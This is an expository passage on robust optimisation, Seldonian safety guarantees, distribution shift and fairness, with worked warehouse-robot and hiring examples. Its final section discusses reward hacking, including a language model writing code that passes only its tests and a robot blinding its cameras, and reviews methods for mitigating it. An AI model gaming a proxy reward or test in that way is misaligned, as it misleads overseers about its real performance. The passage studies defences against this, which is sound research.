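The old penalty weight of 0.85 is also too small. With a penalty of weight λ, the robust slope is 1/2 + λ/4 and the gap is 1 − λ/2, so a weight of 0.85 leaves a gap of 0.575. Reducing the gap to 0.1 takes λ = 1.8.

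The two Pareto frontiers show why. For a gap of g, the slope is 1 − g/2, so the squared error is

known noise: 1 − g + 0.75g²

worst-case noise: 2 − 2g + g²

A small reduction in the gap raises the squared error at a rate of 1 − 1.5g on the first frontier and 2 − 2g on the second. At g = 0.1, these rates are 0.85 and 1.8, the two weights just calculated. On a smooth frontier, the weight that selects a point equals the frontier's steepness there, so a different uncertainty set will usually require a different weight.

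A threshold needs no such adjustment, because |d| ≤ 0.1 requires a slope of at least 0.95 however noisy the résumés are. But the noise does affect how much the threshold increases the squared error, which rises from 0.67 to 0.91 with known noise and from 1.00 to 1.81 in the worst case.

### A price or a limit

Thomas and colleagues prefer a threshold ε because the user can understand its units. In the résumé example, ε is a difference in average prediction error, which an employer can interpret without analysing any data. The weight λ sets how much that difference counts relative to squared error, and few employers would know what value they want.

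This argument is weaker when the harm has a known price. If repairing a damaged parcel costs as much as the firm earns from four deliveries, λ should be 4, and any limit on damaged parcels would be arbitrary. The firm should accept more damage where preventing it is expensive and less where it is cheap. Unlike a fixed limit, a fixed price achieves this.

A threshold also implies a rate of exchange between accuracy and harm, which the user may not have noticed. An employer who insists on a gap of 0.1 accepts a marginal increase of 0.85 units of squared error per unit reduction in the gap if the noise is known, and 1.8 in the worst case. An employer who accepts a rate of at most 1 would remove the gap entirely in the first case but leave a gap of 0.5 in the second. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the employer may trade fairness to applicants for accuracy at all. The objection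 to λ is therefore strongest for harms that have a recognised limit but no agreed rate of exchange with performance, such as discrimination or injury.

### Frontiers when outcomes are uncertain

Researchers have also developed robust methods for problems with several objectives. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2006 method by Kalyanmoy Deb and Himanshu Gupta, which can average each objective over small changes to the solution and then look for the Pareto frontier of these averages. Matthias Ehrgott, Jonas Ide and Anita Schöbel extended worst-case optimisation to several objectives in 2014.

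The worst case is less clear when there are several objectives. Suppose one controller makes 4 deliveries with no collisions on ice, and 10 deliveries with 3 collisions on a dry floor. Another makes 5 deliveries with 2 collisions on both floors. If we take the worst result on each measure separately, the first controller gets 4 deliveries and 3 collisions, and the second gets 5 and 2, so the second seems better on both measures. But the first controller never has 4 deliveries and 3 collisions on the same floor. Ehrgott and co-authors instead compare whole sets of possible outcomes. Under their definition, the second controller does not rule out the first, because its result does not match or beat either of the first controller's results on both measures.

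This comparison avoids rejecting a controller for a combination of results that cannot occur. It can also leave the user with more solutions to choose from, so it does not resolve the objection.

### Worst-case performance within worst-case limits

The robust optimiser's best reply is to put the harm in a constraint:

maximise over θ in Θ: the minimum over e in U of f(θ, e)

subject to h(θ, e) ≤ ε for every e in U

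The user sets ε, as in a Seldonian algorithm, and does not have to choose a weight. With a limit of one collision an hour, this rule selects Slow for the robot with better tyres. In the résumé example, it selects a slope of 0.95. Constraints of this kind were the main subject of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's theory in the 1990s. Thomas and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to robust methods that put the harm in the objective, but not to robust optimisation in general.

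The reply works well for a single decision with a manageable formula. For a sequence of decisions, the corresponding problem is a robust constrained Markov decision process, in which the aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case return among those that keep each measure of harm within its limit in the worst case. A self-driving car, for example, must make good progress and keep a safe distance whatever the weather and the state of the road. Meeting both requirements is much harder than meeting either alone, mainly because performance and harm may be at their worst in different environments.

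Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, give an example of what can be lost this way. To adapt it to the robot, suppose each shift has two parts. In the first, the robot is randomly assigned a delivery or a safety check, each with a probability between 40% and 60%. In the second, it chooses between them. The owner requires an average of at least one check per shift, whatever the true probability.

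A robot that remembers the first part of the shift does whichever task it has not yet done, so every shift has one check and one delivery. A robot that ignores the past must choose a check with some fixed probability q. The requirement is hardest to meet when chance provides checks only 40% of the time, so q must be at least 0.6, which leaves a probability of at most 0.4 for choosing a delivery. Deliveries are scarcest when chance provides them only 40% of the time, so the best average this robot can guarantee is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 deliveries per shift.

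The robot without memory loses a fifth of its guaranteed deliveries because it protects against two environments that cannot both be real. If the probability were known to be 50%, q = 0.5 would give one of each on average, and memory would not help. Without the requirement, memory would not help either, because the uncertainty set is rectangular. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that the robot needs to remember only the current state and how much of the requirement is still to be met.

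### When no penalty weight works

In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, the user can set a limit and let the algorithm find λ. The algorithm raises λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers λ when the policy is strictly within it. This works because, under mild conditions, some λ gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the original, a property called strong duality. This automatic tuning would largely answer the complaint that users cannot choose λ.

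With robustness, a suitable weight may not exist. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a two-state problem. Suppose that in one state the robot is at work and earns 1 point per step towards its objective. In the other, staff check its brakes and it earns 1 point per step towards a separate requirement. After a check it always returns to work. When it tries to leave work for a check, it succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, depending on congestion. Each step counts half as much as the one before.

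Easy departures are the worst case for work, because the robot is often away. Difficult departures are the worst case for checks. Let x be the probability that the robot tries to leave when it is at work. The worst-case totals are then

work: 4 / (2 + 0.75x)

checks: 2x / (8 + x)

Ma and colleagues illustrate their result with a requirement of 1, but no policy can meet that with these numbers, since even x = 1 guarantees only 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1, the best policy has x = 0.42. The table compares this policy with the two extremes on the work total plus λ times the checks total.

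| Policy | Work | Checks | Sum, λ = 2 | Sum, λ = 2.45 | Sum, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave (x = 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best within the limit (x = 0.42) | 1.73 | 0.10 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Always try to leave (x = 1) | 1.45 | 0.22 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

No weight makes the penalised problem select the best acceptable policy. Below a weight of about 2.45, it selects the policy that never has a check, and above that, it selects the policy that always tries to leave, which gives up 16% of the work that the best acceptable policy would guarantee.

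If the departure probability were known, the two totals would always add up to 2, so every policy would lie on a straight frontier and be equally good at λ = 1. Using a separate worst case for each total makes the frontier dip below the straight line between its ends. A weighted sum cannot select a point in that dip, but a limit on checks can. For this problem, choosing ε instead of λ therefore changes which solutions the user can obtain, as well as how easily the user can state a preference.

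### How summed gradients get stuck

Even when a suitable weight exists, training may fail to find the best policy for it. Most methods change a policy in small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective fastest (the gradient). With a penalty, they add the gradients for performance and harm. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with just two environments in which the two gradients cancel at a poor policy, so training can get stuck there.

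A simpler invented example shows how this can happen. A robot chooses between an old and a new route at each of two junctions. Nine trips in ten start at the first junction and the rest at the second. Taking the new route at the second junction saves 10 minutes, and each use of a new route adds 2 penalty points for risk. One possible environment is bad for time savings because the old route from the first junction bypasses the second. Another is bad for risk because every trip from the first junction goes on to the second.

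Suppose the robot has always taken the old route and starts trying the new one 10% of the time at each junction. In the environment that is worst for time, it saves an average of 0.19 minutes a trip. In the environment that is worst for risk, it incurs an average of 0.38 penalty points. If a minute and a point count equally, the change looks harmful, and a learner that takes small steps goes back to the old route. But always taking the new route would save 10 minutes and incur 3.8 points.

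This trap does not arise in a single environment as long as some trips start in every state. A robot at the second junction would save 10 minutes for a 2-point penalty, however rarely it got there, so training would move towards the new route at that junction and then at the other. Summing two worst cases counts the saving only on the few trips that reach the second junction in one environment, but counts the penalty on all the trips that reach it in the other.

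### The epigraph form and its correction

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the gradients. For a cost f(π) to minimise and a constraint h(π) ≤ 0, both already worst-case values, they introduce a target y and solve

minimise over π: the larger of f(π) − y and h(π)

If the result is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and the limit, so the algorithm tries a stricter target. Otherwise, it relaxes the target. This is the epigraph form of the problem. At each step, training improves only the quantity that exceeds its limit by more.

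In the brake-check example, where the robot maximises work, a search between 0 and 2 would find that worst-case work totals of 1 and 1.5 are achievable but 1.75 is not. Continuing to halve the interval leads to 1.73, the value that no penalty weight could select.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the epigraph method on randomly generated problems with five constraints and averaged the results over 10 runs. The three settings were a set of five environments, a rectangular uncertainty set and a single known environment. In all three, the method quickly found a policy that performed well and met the constraints. A penalty method failed to find an acceptable policy with the rectangular set, and a version that averaged its successive policies failed with the five environments.

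They also claimed to prove that the method always gets close to the best policy, but the proof was wrong, and an erratum now withdraws the main guarantee. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, explain the error and give a counterexample with two environments and no constraint. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and another has 0.1. Any small change to the worse policy raises the cost in at least one environment, although switching completely to the better policy lowers it in both. Training that starts at the worse policy with small enough steps therefore stays close to it indefinitely. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) separately proves that robust problems can have such traps.

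Using one gradient at a time avoids the cancellation that can occur when gradients are summed, but it does not avoid the conflict between equally bad environments. The experiments show that the method can work, but they do not measure how often it would fail on other problems.

The 2026 correction also shows, more generally, that even with an (s, a)-rectangular set, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when there are several constraints, and so is deciding whether any policy meets them all. If costs are between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, "nearly optimal" here means within any tolerance below about 0.37, while total costs can be as high as 10. These results apply to policies that depend only on the current state, so they do not establish how hard the problem is for policies that also track how much of a requirement remains.

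Kitamura and co-authors prove that small steps lead to a nearly optimal policy if each policy has only one worst transition model. Another sufficient condition is that one of the worst environments is at least as bad as the others for each individual state and action. Problems with (s, a)-rectangular sets and no constraints meet this second condition, but adding constraints can make it fail because each constraint may have its own worst environment. A designer can sometimes restore a unique worst model by penalising the imagined adversary for moving away from the best estimate, but this changes the problem.

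### Rectified policy optimisation

Ma and colleagues propose a different algorithm that also avoids adding gradients. It keeps a target for the objective and estimates the policy's worst-case result on every measure, then does one of three things:

- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance, it improves that constraint only.
- If the policy meets the constraints but falls short of the target, it improves the objective only.
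- If the policy meets both, it saves the policy and resets the target to the value just achieved.

Training tends to move back and forth across the limit, so an algorithm that does not save acceptable policies may end with a policy that violates it.

Ma and colleagues guarantee that, after T rounds, the shortfall from the best acceptable policy is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between any two transition models in the uncertainty set. Their first version omitted the second term, which they added after reviewers found an error in the proof. Training longer does not remove this term. The permitted violation of the constraints also includes a term that grows with c, so the guarantee weakens as uncertainty grows. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have a bound of the same form.

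The experiments are more encouraging. In a grid world of 4 by 6 squares, a short path to the goal runs beside obstacles and a longer one avoids them. The robot trains on a floor where it always moves as intended and is then tested on a slippery one. The new algorithm learned the longer path, while CRPO, an existing method that handles constraints but not uncertainty, learned the short one. In a standard task with an underpowered car in a valley, the new algorithm's policy broke a speed limit much less than CRPO's when gravity was 20% stronger than in training.

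These comparisons mainly show the benefit of planning for slippery floors or stronger gravity, because CRPO did not plan for them. A better test of the algorithm itself used a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. The robot ran fastest when trained with a robust method that had no constraint, but it exceeded the limit. The new algorithm and a robust penalty method both stayed within the limit, and the new algorithm performed better.

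Penalty methods can still be useful without a guarantee. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) uses penalties to train a policy against an adversary that adjusts the transition model, and reports significant improvements over baseline algorithms in robustness tests. But if breaking a constraint could injure someone, good average results in simulation are a poor substitute for a guarantee.

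### Applying robustness only to the harm

Some of the difficulty comes from demanding worst-case performance as well as worst-case safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) demands only worst-case safety. Its system maximises ordinary expected return, while a separate mechanism, called a shield, blocks choices that would be too dangerous in the worst case.

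The user describes what must not happen and sets p, the largest acceptable probability that it will. The designer uses recorded transitions to build an uncertainty set that contains the true transition probabilities with high confidence. The shield starts with a risk budget of p. At each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state and allows a choice only if the average of those budgets, under the worst-case probabilities in the set, is no more than the current budget.

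Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05. A shortcut leads either to a crowded area, where even the safest policy has a 20% chance of a collision, or to an empty one with no risk. If the chance of reaching the crowded area is at most 25%, the worst-case average is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and the shield allows the shortcut. If that chance could be as high as 30%, the worst-case average is 0.06, so the robot may take the shortcut at most five times in six and must otherwise take a route with no risk.

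Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly those policies that are safe throughout the uncertainty set. The protection applies during learning as well as afterwards, which they say penalty methods cannot guarantee. They report that in experiments the shields kept systems safe and returns improved as the designer collected more data, whereas shields based on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes failed.

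This approach is less conservative because the system gives up performance only to limit the specified harm. A bad environment could still make the robot slow, but many owners would mind that much less than a collision.

### Choosing a limit that some solution can meet

A robust constraint removes the need for λ, but someone still has to choose ε or p. With a limit of three collisions an hour, the robust rule selects Fast for the robot with better tyres, and nothing in the method indicates that three is too many. A threshold also treats all results below it as equally acceptable. An employer who sets the limit at 0.1 gets a gap of 0.1, even if giving up a little more accuracy would have reduced it to 0.05.

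The designer can help by calculating how much error different limits would produce. For the résumé program with worst-case noise, limits of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give squared errors of 1.25, 1.49, 1.81 and 2.00. These are points on the Pareto frontier, so the user is again choosing from it, as Thomas and colleagues said. But the user can now see the consequences in meaningful units and does not have to express the choice as a weight. A Seldonian algorithm requires the same decision about ε.

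The uncertainty set can also make a reasonable limit impossible to meet. In the brake-check example, if congestion could keep the robot from leaving 90% of the time instead of 75%, even a robot that always tried to leave would guarantee a checks total of only 0.095. No policy could then guarantee the required 0.1, even if it would easily reach that total on a typical day. The owner could not tell from the algorithm's failure to find a solution whether the requirement is too strict or the set too wide, and with several constraints it may be impractical to find out whether a solution exists.

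More data can help. Suppose the robot must cross a ramp to make any deliveries, and the owner accepts a 1% chance that it falls. After 100 recorded crossings with no falls, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is 3.0%, so the robot must stay where it is to meet the limit. After 299 crossings with no falls, the bound is just under 1% and the robot can start work. But someone has to accept the risk of those 299 crossings first.

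## What happens to data-based guarantees when deployment differs from the data?

A Seldonian algorithm tests its candidate solution on held-out data, so its guarantee applies only where conditions match those in the data, and often they don't. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that predicts disease fairly in one hospital but may be unfair in another that serves a different community.

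### One detector in two warehouses

Suppose the robot's detector misses 1% of people who wear high-visibility vests and 5% of people who don't. The owner will accept an average miss rate of at most 2%. In the first warehouse 80% of people wear vests, so the average is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.8%

With 40,000 held-out images from that warehouse, a t-test gives an upper bound of 1.9%, and the algorithm returns the detector.

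The owner then sends the robot to a second warehouse, where up to 60% of people have no vest. The detector still misses 1% of people with vests and 5% of people without them, but its average miss rate can reach 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 5% = 3.4%. If q is the share of people without vests, the average is 1% + 4% × q, which is within the 2% limit only if q is at most 25%.

More images from the first warehouse would only confirm the 1.8%. The failure probability δ doesn't help either, because it covers only the chance of an unlucky sample from the first warehouse. The detector exceeds the limit in the second warehouse even if the sample was perfectly representative of the first.

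### Testing over a range of mixtures

In 2022 Stephen Giguere, Thomas and co-workers published a remedy for this kind of mismatch, a family of algorithms called Shifty. The algorithms assume demographic shift, in which the proportions of different groups change but everything within each group stays the same. The user names the attribute that defines the groups and gives either each group's exact proportion in deployment or a range for it. Shifty needs no data from the deployment.

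If the user knows the new proportions, the test gives each held-out record a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. When the share without vests rises from 20% to 60%, each image of such a person counts three times and each image of a person with a vest counts half. Of the 40,000 images, 8,000 show people without vests, and the detector misses 400 of them. It also misses 320 of the 32,000 people with vests. The reweighted miss rate is

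(3 × 400 + 0.5 × 320) / 40,000 = 3.4%

The upper bound is now 3.6%, so the detector fails. The margin for sampling error has grown from 0.11 to 0.25 percentage points because the estimate now depends mainly on the 8,000 images of the rarer group.

If the user gives a range, the test uses the highest upper bound for any mixture in it. For a simple average over two groups, the highest bound is always at one end of the range. Some fairness measures have no such shortcut, so Shifty searches for the highest bound numerically, and the guarantee depends on the search finding it.

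The wider test can change which detector the owner ends up with. A detector that misses 1.8% of people in both groups has the same average miss rate in the first warehouse as the original, but it passes the wider test because its upper bound stays below 2% for every share from 20% to 60%.

The same problem can affect a limit on unfairness. Suppose a program's approval rates for men and women differ by 2 points among local applicants and by 10 points, in the same direction, among applicants from abroad. If 20% of each sex come from abroad, the overall gap is 3.6 points. If 60% do, the gap is 6.8 points, which exceeds a limit of 5 points even though the program treats each kind of applicant as before.

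### What Shifty costs in accuracy

Giguere and co-workers tested Shifty on US census records and on data about Brazilian university students. They reported that Shifty's models stayed fair after demographic shift, while methods that assumed deployment data would match the training data often produced unfair models. They also claimed that, with enough training data, Shifty loses no accuracy.

In *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm the accuracy claim.

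*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data to the expected conditions and then trains a new model. This method was fairer than Shifty, and its accuracy was similar or better, even though Shifty was given the exact test distribution. The paper attributes the difference to Shifty selecting only among models already trained on the original data.

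Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, provide a harder test of Shifty alongside their own method, STABLE. Their starting point is that the overall rate of positive predictions changes in a straight line as one group's share π changes:

overall rate = r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rates in the two groups. If a program approves 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, its overall approval rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population. The slope of that line is the gap between the two groups' rates, so if the rates are equal, the overall rate is the same for every mixture.

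A detector that misses 5% of both groups has the same overall miss rate whatever the groups' shares, but that rate always exceeds a 2% limit. STABLE therefore also requires the overall rate to be close to a chosen target t, by limiting the average of (rate − t)² over many possible shares. Suppose the shares are spread evenly from 10% to 90% and the square root of that average is at most 1 percentage point. By Taturyan and colleagues' bound, the rate is then within 2.7 points of the target for every share in the range, apart from sampling error.

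In one experiment, programs were trained on Californian census data to predict whether adults have high incomes, then tested in 11 other states where between 68% and 95% of residents are White. Every method except ordinary training had a nominal limit of 1 percentage point on the gap between groups.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average gap between groups | Distance from target in the worst state |
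|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Ordinary fairness constraint | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Only Shifty kept the average gap below 1 point, but it lost 10 points of accuracy. Its distance from the target suggests that it gave most people the same prediction, which is an easy way to treat groups equally. On two smaller data sets it also returned no solution in up to half the runs at some limits.

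The last column favours STABLE, since Shifty doesn't try to stay near a target. Even so, the accuracy figures are strong evidence that protection over a range of mixtures reduces accuracy. The average gap of 5.2 points for STABLE is also a reason for caution, because STABLE's guarantee assumes that only the group shares change, and Taturyan and colleagues note that this is not exactly how the states differ.

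### Why a range of shares is easier to state

Shifty tests over a range of mixtures, which brings an uncertainty set back into the data-based approach, and the user has to define that set. But a share in a mixture is much easier to judge than a whole environment. For example, the warehouse owner can count vests at the door without running the robot there.

The set is also much smaller than a general one. Taturyan and colleagues compare it with a ball containing every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the data. To include a mixture with 60% of people without vests, when the data have 20%, the ball needs a radius of

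0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38

A ball of this size also contains distributions in which the detector misses 22% of all people, because it allows misses to become more common within each group. If only the groups' shares change, the worst miss rate over the range of shares is 3.4%. A designer who expects only the shares to change but uses the ball would therefore be protecting against a miss rate more than six times as high as the worst they expect.

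The smaller set is only better if the groups themselves stay the same. If the second warehouse is darker and the detector misses 9% of people without vests there, the average is 2.6% even with the original mixture. Barrainkua and colleagues distinguish demographic shift from three other kinds:

- In covariate shift, the features of the cases change, but a case with given features has the same chance of each outcome.
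- In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, as when a disease is more prevalent in another region.
- In concept shift, the relation between features and outcomes changes, as when patients become resistant to a drug.

They add that most real shifts combine several changes. A range of shares also requires the user to record the relevant attribute in the test data. It can't cover a group missing from the data, because there are no records to reweight.

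### Bounding changes within groups

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, address changes inside the groups. The user limits how far each group's distribution may move, and their method bounds how unfair an existing program could then become. Their simplest bound has the form

unfairness in deployment ≤ unfairness in the data + Σ L_g B_g

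B_g is the largest allowed shift in group g, and L_g limits how fast unfairness can grow with that shift.

For example, suppose a program approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. In deployment, the mix of applicants within each group may change, with up to 5% of the probability in group A and 8% in group B moving to different kinds of applicants. Each approval rate can change by at most the probability that moves, so L_g is 1 for both groups. The gap can therefore grow from 10 points to at most 10 + 5 + 8 = 23 points.

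Chen and colleagues use measures of unfairness that ignore the relative sizes of the groups being compared, so their bound doesn't change when only those sizes change. Shifty covers a different risk, and a user can allow for both. The detector that misses 1.8% of each group stays within the limit for any mix of groups, but if the miss rate within each group could rise by 0.3 points, the worst average would be 2.1%, which is over the limit.

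They compared their bounds with changes in US census data from 2014 to 2018, using programs trained to predict income in individual states. A 2014 program could be less accurate and less fair when reused in 2018. They report estimating useful bounds even when their simplifying assumptions held only approximately. The bounds can be used to assess a finished program, but they don't make it fairer. Someone also still has to choose B_g, which is close to the original difficulty of defining an uncertainty set, because changes within a group are harder to observe than a change in its size.

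### Conditions that keep changing

Conditions can also drift over time, rather than changing once as they do with a second warehouse. Suppose the robot had 1.0 collisions per thousand trips in its first month, and the rate has risen by 0.2 each month since. After six months the average is 1.5, below a limit of 2. But the rate in the sixth month was already 2.0, and if the trend continues it will be 2.2 in the seventh. A test that treats all six months as samples from the same conditions could approve a policy that is about to exceed the limit.

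*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) extends Seldonian algorithms to decision problems that change smoothly. The method forecasts a policy's future performance from its trend and applies the safety test to the forecast. The wild bootstrap estimates how wrong the forecast could be. In its usual form, it fits a trend to the past results, randomly flips the signs of the deviations from that trend, and fits a new trend to the altered history. Repeating this many times gives a spread of forecasts. Each period keeps the size of its own deviation, so the noise can be larger in some periods than in others.

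This assumes that conditions change smoothly rather than stay the same, which is more realistic for wear on a robot's tyres. It doesn't help with a floor that freezes overnight, because the autumn's trend doesn't predict it. A designer who knows that floors can freeze could include ice in an uncertainty set without any records of it.

Deployment can also cause conditions to differ from the data. Chen and colleagues point out that people who want loans may alter their applications, or stop applying, in response to the program that assesses them. Similarly, warehouse workers who learn to trust the robot may stop wearing vests, which raises the share of people it tends to miss.

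### Records that are wrong

Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee can fail if the records are false. Pinar Ozisik and Thomas studied this problem in 2020. On a web page about the research, Thomas reports that Ozisik found that accidental corruption or malicious changes to the data can cause significant violations of Seldonian guarantees, particularly in reinforcement learning.

A small amount of tampering can make an unsafe system pass its safety test. A detector that misses 60 of 1,000 people should fail a test that limits the miss rate to 5%. But if someone marks 30 of the misses as successes, the measured miss rate falls to 3.0% and the t-test gives an upper bound of 3.9%, so the detector passes. False records can do more damage when the algorithm reweights data from an old policy to assess a new one. If one record has a weight of 50, changing it can move an average over 1,000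 records by 5 percentage points.

The owner could protect the test by assuming that up to 3% of the records are false and allowing for the worst 3%. This assumption defines another uncertainty set, over data sets. It would raise the tampered detector's upper bound to about 7%, so that detector would fail. But it would also raise the bound for an untampered detector that misses only 2% of people to about 6%, so that one would fail too. If the same proportion of records could be false, collecting more images would reduce the sampling error but not the allowance for false records.

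### Combining the two guarantees

A user can ask for both kinds of protection in a single requirement. If U is the uncertainty set and g(θ, e) is positive when solution θ breaks the limit in environment e, the algorithm a must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D), e) ≤ 0 for every e in U) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability covers errors from the limited data D, and the uncertainty set U covers differences between the data and deployment. An ordinary Seldonian guarantee is the special case in which U has one member, the environment that produced the data. Shifty uses a set of mixtures as U. If the user knew exactly how much harm each solution causes in each environment, the requirement would reduce to an ordinary robust constraint.

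The user can sometimes estimate the set from data too. Suppose the owner counts 400 randomly chosen people at the second warehouse and finds 200 without vests. The true share is then at most about 55%, with an error probability of 2.5%. If the safety test for shares up to 55% also has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance that either step fails is at most 5%. This still assumes that the detector's accuracy within each group is the same at both warehouses, which the owner can't check by counting vests.

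The two approaches therefore combine well for setting limits on harm, but they treat performance differently. A Seldonian algorithm can maximise the expected result within its limits, whereas robust optimisation normally maximises the worst-case result. Thomas and colleagues object that robust optimisation requires users to define a small set containing the true environment, but their own approach has the same requirement once deployment may differ from the data. Using a range of shares makes that set easier to define when only the mixture changes. Neither method gives a guarantee to a user who can't say how else conditions might differ.

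## Can robust optimisation cover uncertainty about the reward itself?

The methods described so far assume that the designer can measure good behaviour correctly. In practice, designers often train a system on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A policy may then get a high proxy reward in ways the designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its cameras, and a language model rewarded for passing software tests can write code that works only on those tests.

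One proposed remedy is to fill the uncertainty set with candidate reward functions, any of which might be the true one.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed inverse reward design, an early method for finding such candidates. It treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true objective and infers which objectives would have made that reward a sensible choice in the training environment. Suppose the warehouse designer rewards speed after testing the robot only on clean concrete. Because the tests included no chemical spills, that reward was sensible whether driving through one is harmless or disastrous. A robot that keeps both possibilities in its set and plans for the worse one will drive around the spill.

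### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define a much larger set in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They build on 2025 work by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, in which the designer has a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. Laidlaw and co-workers assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as training on such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy.

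Liu and colleagues rescale rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Their uncertainty set contains every reward R for which

average of R = 0, average of R² = 1, average of (R × proxy) = r

where all the averages are under the reference policy. They then look for the policy π that solves

maximise over π: the minimum over R in the set of the average of R under π

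The set has infinitely many members, but the inner minimum has a formula. For each situation and action, let L be the share of time that π spends there divided by the share that the reference policy spends there. Let χ² be the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, which measures how far π departs from it, and let P be the average proxy reward under π. The worst-case reward is then

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

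Liu and colleagues derive this by Lagrangian duality, but there is a shorter derivation. Every reward in the set equals r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The proxy part contributes rP. The part of L − 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy has size √(χ² − P²), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of Z under π is at least −√(χ² − P²). It reaches that value when Z is most negative where π has increased its time the most.

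For example, suppose the warehouse robot's proxy counts parcel scans, and its reference policy divides its time equally among four tasks.

| Task | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Balanced policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry large parcels | 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Carry small parcels | 1 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Tidy shelves | −1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Patrol | −1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

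The balanced and narrow policies both have a proxy reward of 1. With r = 0.5, the balanced policy has χ² = 1 and a worst-case reward of 0.5. The narrow policy has χ² = 3 and a worst-case reward of 0.5 − 0.87 × √2, or about −0.72. This worst case occurs when the true reward is −0.72 for small parcels and 1.72 for large ones. The proxy is then right about parcels in general but wrong about small parcels, the only kind the narrow policy carries.

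If the true reward is in the set, and π never does anything that the reference policy never does, the formula is a lower bound on how much π improves on the reference policy. A positive value therefore rules out reward hacking. Requiring the true reward to be in the set is the same containment assumption as before, applied to rewards. It can be relaxed slightly when P is positive, because the bound then also holds if the true correlation is higher than r, though not if it is lower.

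### Comparison with regularised training

Laidlaw and co-workers had proposed ORPO, a method that penalises leaving the reference policy by maximising the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². With rewards rescaled as above, the multiple is √(1 − r²), which never exceeds 1. Dividing the worst-case formula by r gives a similar objective, but the multiple is √(1 − r²)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches 0. Its penalty also excludes the part of a change that the proxy itself measures, because of the P² inside the square root.

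Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated tasks, training each policy with five random seeds:

- In Traffic, the proxy rewards vehicle speed in place of short commutes.
- In Pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In Glucose, the proxy is the patient's expected costs, and the true reward measures blood sugar.
- In Tomato, the robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
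- In the language task, a model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

In the table, the reference policy scores 0 on every measure.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
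| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max–min method has a better worst case than ORPO in every task, though it was designed to improve this. On the true reward, ORPO does better in three tasks and worse in two. Part of the max–min method's improvement in the worst case comes from estimating L more carefully. When Liu and colleagues estimated L as carefully for ORPO, its worst case rose from −27.5 to −8.8 in Glucose, and in Tomato it reached −1.1, slightly better than the max–min method's.

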